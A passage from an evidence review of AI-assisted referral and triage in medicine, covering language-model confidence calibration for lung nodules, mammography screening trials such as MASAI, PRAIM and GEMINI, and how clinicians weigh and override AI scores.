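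The study tested five language models on 955 nodules and built its system around the best, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Platt scaling reduced Gemini's ECE from 0.085 to 0.042 and raised the share of cases it could handle from 65.5% to 76.5%. The rest went to Certain-Net. Together, the two models were right 86.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% for Gemini alone and 85.1% for Certain-Net alone. So stated confidence can be useful when it is recalibrated on similar cases.

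No doctor receives the difficult cases, so the study can't show how well the system would work with real specialists. The system would not save radiologists much work, because they must first rate the features of every nodule. The combination ranked nodules slightly less well than Certain-Net alone (AUC 0.920 versus 0.933).

The range from 22% to 78% also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. A nodule with a 20% chance of being malignant is labelled "benign" without a second opinion. In the earlier worked example, which gave a missed disease 20 times the weight of a false alarm, the patients worth referring had risks between 1.7% and 24%, which barely overlaps with this range. When Islam and colleagues lowered the cut-off for "malignant" from 50% to 30% in a comparison with the combined judgement of several radiologists, sensitivity rose from 94.2% to 96.7% and specificity fell from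 87.8% to 80.1%. But they chose the deferral range for its balance between performance and the number of cases passed on, without assigning a weight to a missed cancer.

They also calculated an upper limit for the system's error rate on new cases. The limit should hold with 95% probability for each test group. On average, the observed error rate was 13.1% and the limit was 21.9%. The limit counts both types of error equally and applies only to new patients who resemble those in the study.

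In the study, 55% of the nodules counted as malignant, while most nodules found in screening are benign. If 5% were malignant and nothing else changed, scores of 22% and 78% would correspond to risks of about 1% and 13%. The system would then label some nodules "malignant", without a second opinion, when the risk was only about 13%. The researchers also excluded nodules that radiologists had rated as halfway between benign and malignant, although a second opinion may matter most for these cases. The study's labels were radiologists' ratings, with no biopsy to confirm them, and the researchers did not test the system at another hospital.

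### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from small, cheap or old models. The brain MRI models had between 3 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), although some were new in 2026. Dolphin and Knowles left out the most expensive models because of their cost. GPT-4o-mini in particular is a poor guide to what current models can do. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of 333 clinical tasks, it got 51.4% of the diagnoses right, compared with 83.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.7% for Claude Opus 5.

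More accurate diagnosis makes any referral system safer, but it doesn't necessarily make a model's stated confidence more informative. If a model is right in 91% of cases and always states a confidence of 91%, no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) tested models from three families, with between 2 and 38 billion parameters, on questions about medical images. Overconfidence persisted in the larger models and with several styles of prompt, including asking the model to reason step by step. Byun recommends recalibrating confidence scores as standard practice.

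The leading commercial models are much larger, and their stated confidence has improved on general questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the ECE was 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.086 for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, about the same as for GPT-5. But the same model can perform very differently on a medical task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, the worst of these models, but its error on the lung nodules was only 0.085 even before recalibration. The questions and prompts were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a hospital that relied on general results could easily reject a usable model or accept a bad one.

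## Clinical studies of referral by AI score

Researchers have tested most of the referral rules above only on old records. If the software flags a woman whom the radiologists didn't recall, often nobody knows whether she had cancer at the time. And because the radiologists never saw the score, the records can't show how it would have changed their decisions. Prospective studies, which run the software on new patients as they arrive, can address both problems.

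The largest of these studies are in breast screening, where referral means a recall for further tests. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. A score that showed which mammograms need less attention could therefore save a lot of work.

### One reader or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual two readers or to reading guided by Transpara, a program from ScreenPoint Medical that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. The score is a rank, designed so that about a tenth of mammograms get each value, which means that a 10 doesn't indicate that the woman probably has cancer.

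*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first report on the trial, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the trial used the score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, so nobody was cleared without a human reader. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group.

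The table covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group. (It leaves out 306 whose mammograms the program couldn't score.)

| Score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

A second reader is much more useful at a score of 10 than at lower scores. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 9% more at the detection rates in this trial. If a second reader adds 9% at every score, the 2,875 second readings at a score of 10 found about 17 extra cancers, and 36,815 second readings at the lower scores would have found about three.

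*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the whole trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group, and the number of readings was 44% lower. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group. The AI group had only seven more false positives, so almost all of the 83 additional recalls were of women who had cancer.

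The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is within that margin. The result doesn't establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a decrease and an increase.

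Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This sensitivity counts only known cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in that group and 93 in the other, a difference of only 11. Some of the remaining 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis).

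The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of these in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. Later screening rounds should show whether earlier detection has reduced the number of advanced cancers.

MASAI used the AI score to assign readers and also showed it to them. Lång and colleagues did this deliberately, expecting radiologists to look harder at high-scoring mammograms and to recall fewer women with low scores. A hospital that used the score to assign readers but hid it from them couldn't count on the same results. Results could also differ elsewhere because the trial's 16 radiologists worked at a single centre, used one make of X-ray machine and were mostly very experienced. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions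 have already started to introduce AI-supported screening.

### "Normal" tags and a safety net

In Germany, the PRAIM study used two cut-offs with a gap between them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI software. Vara, which makes the software, employed some of the authors.

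The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net": if the radiologist judged one of them normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software showed nothing for the mammograms in between. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues call the tags and alerts "confident" predictions, but both depend on how suspicious the mammogram looks. In the terms used earlier, the mammograms between the two groups form a band of disease probability.

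Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them (48%). After further discussion they recalled 541 of these women, and 204 (38%) had cancer, about twice the usual share among recalled women. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts, because finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

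Radiologists sometimes disagreed with the "normal" tag. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had the tag and found 20 cancers among them. They read mammograms with the tag faster, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with no tag or alert.

After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. In situ cancers account for about 60% of the increase in detection, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

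The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI software after they could see its "normal" tags. Some used it to get through the "normal" mammograms quickly, then switched to their old software for the rest, which had better zoom and made it easier to discuss marked images with colleagues. The control group therefore contained more of the suspicious mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and reweight the data to compare cases with similar readers and the same AI prediction.

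Without the reweighting, the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the reweighting. The increase in detection depends on it less, because the AI group also had the higher detection rate in the raw figures (6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0). A check with a placebo in place of the AI software found almost no effect, as it should, but the confidence interval was wide (−9.9% to 11.6%). MASAI is stronger evidence because it assigned women to the groups at random.

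### Clearing women without a human reader

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms, though no woman was actually cleared without a reading. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the results of a trial that Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran with 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. Under the AI strategy, mammograms with a Transpara score of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reader, and two radiologists with AI support read those that scored 8 to 10. Every mammogram also went through ordinary double reading without AI, so no woman was sent home on the basis of the AI score alone.

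The AI strategy needed 22,768 readings instead of 62,602, a fall of 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary reading, a rise of 15.2%. The recall rate rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5%. The researchers had set a limit of 5% on any relative increase, so the strategy failed its test on recalls. (A trade-press report, Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly says that it passed.)

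A fixed limit on recalls does not depend on what the recalls find. Under both strategies, 13.2% of recalled women had cancer, which implies about 190 extra false alarms for 30 extra cancers, or roughly six per cancer. NICE's 3% referral threshold corresponds to about 32 false alarms per cancer. By that standard the extra recalls were well worth making, although a disproportionate number of the extra cancers were in situ.

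Ordinary reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. The software had cleared 11 of them, and radiologists using the software had read the examinations for the other 13 without recalling the women. Nine of the 11 were on tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional kind of mammogram. Allegretto reports how far the number of readings fell for each kind of examination, which implies that about 10,800 ordinary mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations scored 1 to 7. The software therefore missed 0.2 cancers per 1,000 ordinary mammograms it cleared, the same rate as in MASAI, but 1 per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations it cleared.

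The same score may therefore mean a risk several times higher on one kind of image than on the other. The numbers are small, and part of the difference may be because radiologists can see cancers on tomosynthesis that neither they nor the software would find on an ordinary mammogram. Still, a clinic that clears women by score should check the cut-off separately for each kind of image.

The trial can't show whether the AI strategy would change the number of interval cancers, because every woman had the benefit of both strategies.

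### What each cut-off trades

One way to compare two cut-offs is to count how many unneeded recalls the stricter one avoids for each additional cancer it misses. At a 3% threshold, the stricter cut-off is better if that number is above 32.

Besides PRAIM, two sources give enough detail to include here. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* scored 122,969 old Norwegian mammograms from 1 to 10 and estimated what would have happened if those with low scores had been cleared. A review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, includes a Danish simulation in which Transpara replaced one reader, with two cut-offs for recall.

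| Stricter rule | More lenient rule | Unneeded recalls avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: clear "normal" mammograms unread | Read them all | 67 |
| Norway: clear scores 1–5 | Read them all | about 60 |
| Norway: clear scores 1–9 | Clear scores 1–5 | 19 |
| Denmark: software flags scores above 9.71 | Above 9.57 | 15 |

(The second figure is very rough, because the Norwegian detection rates differ by only 0.01 percentage points, from 0.61% to 0.60%.)

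A programme that would accept up to 32 unneeded recalls to find one cancer should clear the lowest-scoring half of mammograms without a radiologist reading them, since reading them leads to about 60 unneeded recalls for each cancer found. It shouldn't clear every mammogram scoring up to 9, because that would miss one cancer for every 19 unneeded recalls avoided. MASAI's rule for scores of 1 to 9 is a compromise in which each mammogram gets one reading instead of two, so a radiologist may still find a cancer.

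These ratios leave out the radiologists' time. In PRAIM, radiologists read each of the 262,055 "normal" mammograms twice and found 45 cancers, or one for every 11,600 readings. Radiologists using the AI software spent an average of 39 seconds on such a mammogram, and at that rate each cancer took about 126 hours of reading to find. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time. In MASAI, radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,000 readings at scores of 1 to 7 and one for about every 212 at scores of 8 and 9.

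The ratios also include only detected cancers. If a radiologist overlooked a cancer on a "normal" mammogram, clearing the mammogram unread would have made no difference, but a better reader might have found the cancer.

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million mammograms and found that using an AI score to decide who reads a mammogram reduced recalls by 11% and left the detection rate about the same. They classed 11 of the 13 studies as retrospective. A retrospective study can rarely show that the software would have caught a cancer the original radiologists missed, which may be why the pooled detection rate barely changed while MASAI's rose by 29%.

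### Letting the software decide when it is certain

All the studies so far route mammograms by disease probability, or by a rank based on it. A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested a rule that starts with uncertainty. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, the model gives each mammogram a probability of malignancy and a separate estimate of how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is above a cut-off, two radiologists read the mammogram, whatever the probability. Otherwise the model decides alone, recalling the woman if the probability is high and clearing her if it is low.

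A rule based on disease probability usually gives the highest-scoring mammograms the most human attention, whereas Verboom's rule leaves some of them entirely to the model. In the test, the model alone would have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom acknowledges that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the recalls.

The researchers used 41,469 old mammograms, half to choose the cut-offs and half to test them. Radiologists would have read 61.9% of the mammograms. Screening would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.7, and the recall rate would have been almost the same, at just under 24 per 1,000. The model ranked mammograms much better when it was certain, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 for the others. Of the women whose cancer was found at screening, it would have confidently cleared only one, and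 one of her two original radiologists had also judged her mammogram normal.

The cut-offs were meant to reproduce the results of double reading, so the rule keeps the Dutch programme's existing balance between missed cancers and recalls. A programme that wanted a different balance would have to choose both cut-offs again.

The uncertainty measure that worked best is the entropy of the model's average probability for the most suspicious spot on the mammogram. For a yes-or-no question, entropy depends only on the probability, peaking at 50% and falling to zero at 0% and 100%. The rule therefore refers a band of cases centred on 50% to the radiologists, much like the confidence rule that performed badly in the earlier worked example.

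It probably did better here because the model's percentages are far from the true risks. The release describes one mammogram with an uncertainty of 0.57 that counted as certain and another with 0.86 that counted as uncertain, so the cut-off lies between the two. In bits, the usual unit, an entropy of 0.57 corresponds to a probability of about 13% (or 87%). Every woman in the uncertain group therefore had a spot that the model gave a probability of at least 13%, yet fewer than 1% of these women had cancer. A band around 50% on the model's scale includes many women whose true risk is low but not negligible, and a radiologist's opinion is most useful for these women. Recalibrating the model would change which women the same uncertainty cut-off selects.

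Verboom and colleagues also tried a rule that ignored uncertainty. It cleared the mammograms with the lowest scores and sent the rest to two radiologists. Under this rule, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of the mammograms to match the usual detection and recall rates. This high figure may not be due only to ignoring uncertainty, because the rule also did not allow women to be recalled without a radiologist's reading, as the uncertainty rule did. Nobody has yet tested the uncertainty rule in a prospective trial.

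### When radiologists overrule the software

Except in the Dutch simulation, a person had to agree before a flag from the software led to a recall. How much the software can improve detection then depends on which flags people accept.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, in which an AI program called Mia ran in the background while two people read each of 10,889 mammograms as usual. Some co-authors worked for Mia's maker. If Mia recommended recall and the two readers did not, other readers reviewed the case. This happened for 1,345 women (12.4%). The reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, seven invasive, in addition to the 106 found by ordinary reading.

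Four unneeded recalls for each extra cancer found is a good ratio by any standard discussed so far. Most reviews were also quick, with 63% taking 30 seconds or less. Reviewers most often rejected a flag because the area looked the same on the woman's earlier mammograms. With a stricter cut-off, they would have made about ten fewer recalls and found one fewer cancer, so the more lenient cut-off is better if finding one more cancer is worth more than avoiding nine unneeded recalls.

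De Vries and colleagues then simulated 16 other ways of using the same scores. They preferred one that kept the extra review but let Mia replace the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader both classified the woman as healthy. This would have found 10.4% more cancers than ordinary reading, with almost the same number of recalls. It would have reduced the number of readings by 31% if one person reviewed each case flagged for extra review, but by only 19% if three did.

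Mia flagged 14.6% of women for recall, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. Its maker had advised recalibrating it first, but there was no time. Kelly and colleagues had to reset the cut-offs for Google's software when they ran it on new mammograms.

GEMINI can't yet show how many of the 1,290 rejected flags were right, but a study of old mammograms with 39 months of follow-up gives some idea. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's software for 45,602 women from two London centres. When a centre's rules called for arbitration, in which a panel decides whether to recall the woman, pairs of readers made that decision anew for the study. Google staff co-wrote the paper.

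The readers overruled the software in 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 appeared before the next screening round (interval cancers), and 52 were found at that round. Before arbitration, the first reader and the software had together flagged 32% of interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. Arbitration removed most of this advantage in finding interval cancers early, reducing the figures to 9% and 6% respectively.

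Not all of the 93 were clear mistakes by the readers. Researchers knew the position of the cancer in 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the software had marked the wrong place. It had flagged the right woman, perhaps by luck, but a reader who examined the marked area would have been right to see no cancer there. In 24 women, the software had marked the cancer and nothing else, and these look more like missed opportunities to detect it.

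The readers also had to reject many false alarms. The reported sensitivities and specificities imply that arbitration in the AI arm cleared about 3,900 women without cancer and about 117 with it. Roughly 3% of the women it cleared therefore had cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. The 3% figure is close to NICE's referral threshold, and some of those cancers would not have been visible yet. Recalling all these women would have been hard to justify, so the gain would have to come from identifying which flags were more likely to indicate cancer.

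After arbitration, the two arms had similar results. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with it and 96.5% without. Sensitivity was low in both arms because the study included cancers found up to three years later. Correct recalls were rejected at arbitration in the all-human arm as well. Of the 352 cancers found in the original screening, about 26 were missed after the new arbitration in the human arm, and about 27 were missed in the AI arm.

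The software halved the number of ordinary readings of these mammograms but increased the number of arbitrations, by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. The second centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the software disagreed with the first reader much more often than a second person did. Warren and colleagues estimate that the software would still save 40% of the reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Sossavi and colleagues found a similar pattern across earlier studies and warn that replacing the second reader may simply shift work to arbitration.

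### Skin lesions and remote consultations

Evidence about referral from primary care is much weaker. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that measured more than accuracy, after excluding 389 publications that reported only technical performance. Twenty of the 33 took place under experimental conditions, often with doctors judging stored images.

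In one prospective study of routine care, 15% to 31% of the skin lesions were eligible for discharge after an AI assessment. At 15%, the software would save about half as many appointments as at 31%. To know whether discharge was safe, researchers would have to follow the discharged patients long enough for any missed melanomas to appear.

Only one of the 33 studies directly observed a change in how doctors managed their patients. With AI help, doctors removed 84 of 190 benign moles instead of 104, and missed no melanomas. This reduced unnecessary surgery after a doctor had examined the mole, but it doesn't show that an AI score can determine who needs to see a specialist.

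The evidence on remote consultations is even thinner. Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, found six studies of AI that advises clinicians during phone, video or text consultations. None showed a reduction in unnecessary referrals judged against an independent standard. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence on the main clinical outcomes as low or very low. Their review also has weaknesses, since one person selected the studies and they registered the review only after completing it.

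The study closest to a referral decision covered 461 virtual urgent-care visits. Independent reviewers rated the AI's initial recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' final ones in 67.1%. The AI was better at spotting warning signs and suggesting the tests or referrals they called for, while the physicians were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department. But the study left out cases in which the AI had low confidence, so the 77.1% applies only to cases in which it was more confident. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI.

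An experiment with 121 clinicians shows that better predictions can lead to more testing. The clinicians judged simulated cases of possible strep throat with help from either a familiar checklist or an AI that the researchers had set up to always give correct advice. The AI improved their predictions, but for patients without the infection, they requested a confirmatory test in 45% or 51% of cases, depending on how the AI's advice was explained, compared with 30% with the checklist.

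## How physicians respond to confidence scores and to a model that abstains

Most referral systems show the software's score to a clinician who already has an opinion about the patient. The result depends on how confident the clinician is, whether that confidence is justified, and how much the score changes the decision.

### How well doctors' confidence tracks their accuracy

Without software, doctors usually seek a second opinion because they doubt their own diagnosis, and they often doubt it too little. In a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, described in Harvard RMF's *Bold and Wrong*, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They generally didn't ask for more tests or consultations on the harder cases.

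In *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) designed a fairer test than two cases that almost nobody could solve. They gave 52 French GPs, emergency physicians and neurologists 60 written cases of acute headache and asked whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. Half the cases contained at least one warning sign that makes a headache urgent under official guidelines. After each decision, the physicians rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

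The 52 physicians were right 78.6% of the time but 87.5% confident on average, and 46 of them were overconfident. Their confidence was typically about four percentage points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The table shows the results for each decision, based on the average physician's 60 answers.

| Decision | Cases | Share wrong | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
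|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 26.1 | 17% | 89.0% | 81.7% |
| Not urgent | 33.9 | 25% | 87.7% | 84.2% |

Physicians who wrongly sent a patient home were nearly as confident as those who did so correctly. If physicians asked for help only when they felt unsure, they would catch false alarms more easily than missed emergencies, which usually do more harm.

GPs and neurologists also applied different thresholds for urgency. Of 30 urgent cases, GPs missed 10.6 on average and neurologists 4.3. Of 30 non-urgent cases, GPs judged 2.8 urgent on average and neurologists 6.8. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they told urgent cases from non-urgent ones, so much of the gap probably comes from their thresholds. Nobody had told the physicians that half the cases were urgent, and GPs, who see few emergencies, may have kept to a threshold that suits everyday practice.

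The wider literature is less consistent. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed how well confidence matched accuracy. Clinicians' confidence often did not match their accuracy, whatever their experience, and some studies found too little confidence rather than too much. In one experiment, explicit instructions to consider other diagnoses improved both accuracy and calibration. Asking doctors to reflect without further guidance, or sending them on a course, did not seem to help.

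Evidence that low confidence leads doctors to seek help is also mixed. Aiyer and colleagues cite one study in which less confident American hospital doctors ordered more tests, and another that linked higher confidence to more referrals. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which trainee internists wanted to consult an additional resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

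More confidence can lead to more referrals because confidence in a diagnosis is different from confidence in what to do next. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low* (Sloane, Matin and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a remark about being unsure of the diagnosis but sure of what the patient needed. A GP can be certain that a patient should see a cardiologist without knowing what is wrong with the patient's heart.

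### Trust, agreement and better decisions

Clinicians may report more trust in software, follow its advice more often, or make better decisions. Any of these can happen without the others, but studies of how clinicians respond to software often treat them as the same outcome.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows with simple arithmetic how the same rate of agreement with software can produce different accuracy. Suppose the software is right in two of three yes-or-no cases, and a doctor follows it in two of the three. All three decisions are right if the doctor overrules the wrong answer, but only one is right if the doctor overrules a right answer and follows the wrong one.

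In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much physicians trusted software-drawn outlines of infected areas on spinal MRI scans. Nine physicians each rated 30 cases, 15 with the outline alone and 15 with the outline and a coloured map of where the software was uncertain. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 with the map and 3.2 without it, and the average review took 38.6 seconds with the map and 45.2 without it.

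These results don't show that the map improved anyone's decisions. Duan and colleagues chose ten good outlines, ten middling ones and ten poor ones. A useful map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, but the researchers report only overall averages. They also didn't measure whether physicians corrected the errors. The map highlighted the faulty area in four of five obvious failures, so it could have helped. It raised trust most among the three junior doctors, by 0.9 points, but that is good only if they trusted the right outlines.

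In the strep throat experiment, by contrast, clinicians trusted the software less than the familiar checklist, even though it improved their predictions. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, studied software that looks for the infection in smartphone pictures of the throat. Average trust was 4.95 for the checklist and 4.65 or 4.62 for the software, depending on how it explained its advice, according to Ba Srada and colleagues. The software's advice was always correct, so a clinician who followed it blindly would have appeared to have excellent judgment.

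### Confidence after a positive and a negative result

In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed clinicians in two Danish emergency departments about how a fracture-detection tool affected their confidence in their own readings. The tool puts a red box around a suspected fracture and shows no probability. Of the 56 doctors, nurses, medical students and chiropractic staff who responded, 54 said they felt more confident when the tool found a fracture. Only 32 felt more confident ruling out a fracture when the tool found nothing, and 21 said they did not.

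Jul and colleagues find this surprising because developers usually design such tools to miss few fractures, even if that means more false alarms. A negative result should therefore be more reliable than a positive one. But the respondents' caution is reasonable in some ways. They can inspect the spot marked by a red box, while an unmarked X-ray gives them no particular spot to check. Sending someone home with a broken bone is also usually worse than an unneeded follow-up, so they need stronger evidence to rule a fracture out.

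The survey measured respondents' feelings and did not test their accuracy. In the same hospitals, a radiologist or specially trained radiographer reviews the X-rays with an orthopaedic doctor the next working day. The share of patients whose treatment changed after this review did not differ significantly between the periods before, during and after the tool's introduction. Higher confidence alone is not evidence that the tool improved treatment, though a small benefit could have gone unnoticed because many patients would have had the right treatment anyway.

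*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that, in practice, radiologists using software that detects blood clots in the lung accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. This need not contradict the Danish survey, because radiologists who expect to find no clot have little reason to dispute a negative result, even if it adds little to their confidence.

When the radiologists disagreed with the software, later scans supported them more often if they had diagnosed a clot it missed than if they had dismissed one it marked. Their less reliable overrides were therefore the ones that could leave a clot untreated. Readers at mammography arbitration similarly dismissed some correct flags. Disagreement fell sharply after the software arrived and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or they may have developed automation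 bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The rate of disagreement doesn't show which happened.

### The 1.7% override rate

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians overrode 1.7% of diagnoses with 90–99% confidence and 99.3% of those with 70–79%. The paper describes this as near-complete clinical acceptance of high-confidence diagnoses, though such a low override rate may not mean that clinicians know when to believe a model.

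In the study, a language model, Qwen 2.5, diagnosed 6,689 cardiovascular cases from old hospital records and gave a confidence level for each. No clinician took part, and a diagnosis counted as "overridden" if a formula gave it a total score below a cut-off. The formula added weighted scores for the model's confidence, the diagnosis's similarity to the one in the patient's records, and the length of the text.

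The weights depend on the model's own rating of how clear its explanation is. At the middle of three levels, confidence has a weight of 0.6, similarity 0.3 and length 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.65. A diagnosis with the highest confidence score and a suitable length gets 0.70 from those two alone, so the formula accepts it even if it barely resembles the recorded diagnosis. With the lowest confidence score, 0.5, the same diagnosis gets 0.40 and needs a similarity of at least 0.83 to be accepted.

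The 1.7% follows largely from the weight the researchers gave to confidence, so it shows neither good judgement nor mere compliance. (The paper gives the count as 390 of 2,298, which would be 17%, but its other totals imply 40, or 1.7%.) The overall override rate fell from 88% to 33% because the researchers adjusted the system's settings, not because any doctor came to trust it. A clinic couldn't use the formula on a new patient because it requires the true diagnosis. Yu and colleagues plan to compare their override rates with those of real physicians.

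Even a 1.7% override rate among real doctors would be hard to interpret without knowing how often the advice was wrong. The doctors could have caught every error if 1.7% of the confident diagnoses were wrong, but they would have accepted most of the errors if 10% were wrong.

### Radiologists and calibrated probabilities

The best evidence on how specialists use probabilities comes from an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In its main design, 159 radiologists each estimated the probability of various findings in 60 chest X-rays. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), each radiologist read 15 cases in each of four conditions, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history.

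The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's probabilities did not. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that the researchers had told the radiologists the probabilities were well calibrated, but many still replaced confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading. The software and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so much of their evidence overlaps.

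A made-up example shows how the errors combine. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the software puts one patient's probability at 50%, and the radiologist has noticed nothing on the X-ray that the software hasn't taken into account. The correct probability is then 50%, whatever the radiologist thinks. The table shows what happens if the radiologist's own impression triples the odds of disease or divides them by three. "Half weight" means that the radiologist also counts only half of the software's evidence, measured in log-odds.

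| Radiologist's impression | Radiologist alone | Treats the two as independent | Also gives the software half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Not suspicious | 3.6% | 25% | 10% |

When the radiologist and the software both suspect disease, the two errors have opposite effects, and in this example they cancel out. When they disagree, both errors keep the radiologist too close to their first impression. The radiologist estimates the risk at 10% when it is 50%, so with a referral threshold of 15% the patient would go home. The radiologist makes the worst use of the software's advice in cases of disagreement, where it matters most.

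Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the software alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. That seems too strong as a general rule, because radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers when they could see the AI score. But the MASAI radiologists had instructions on whom to recall, whereas those in the experiment had to decide for themselves how much a probability should change their minds.

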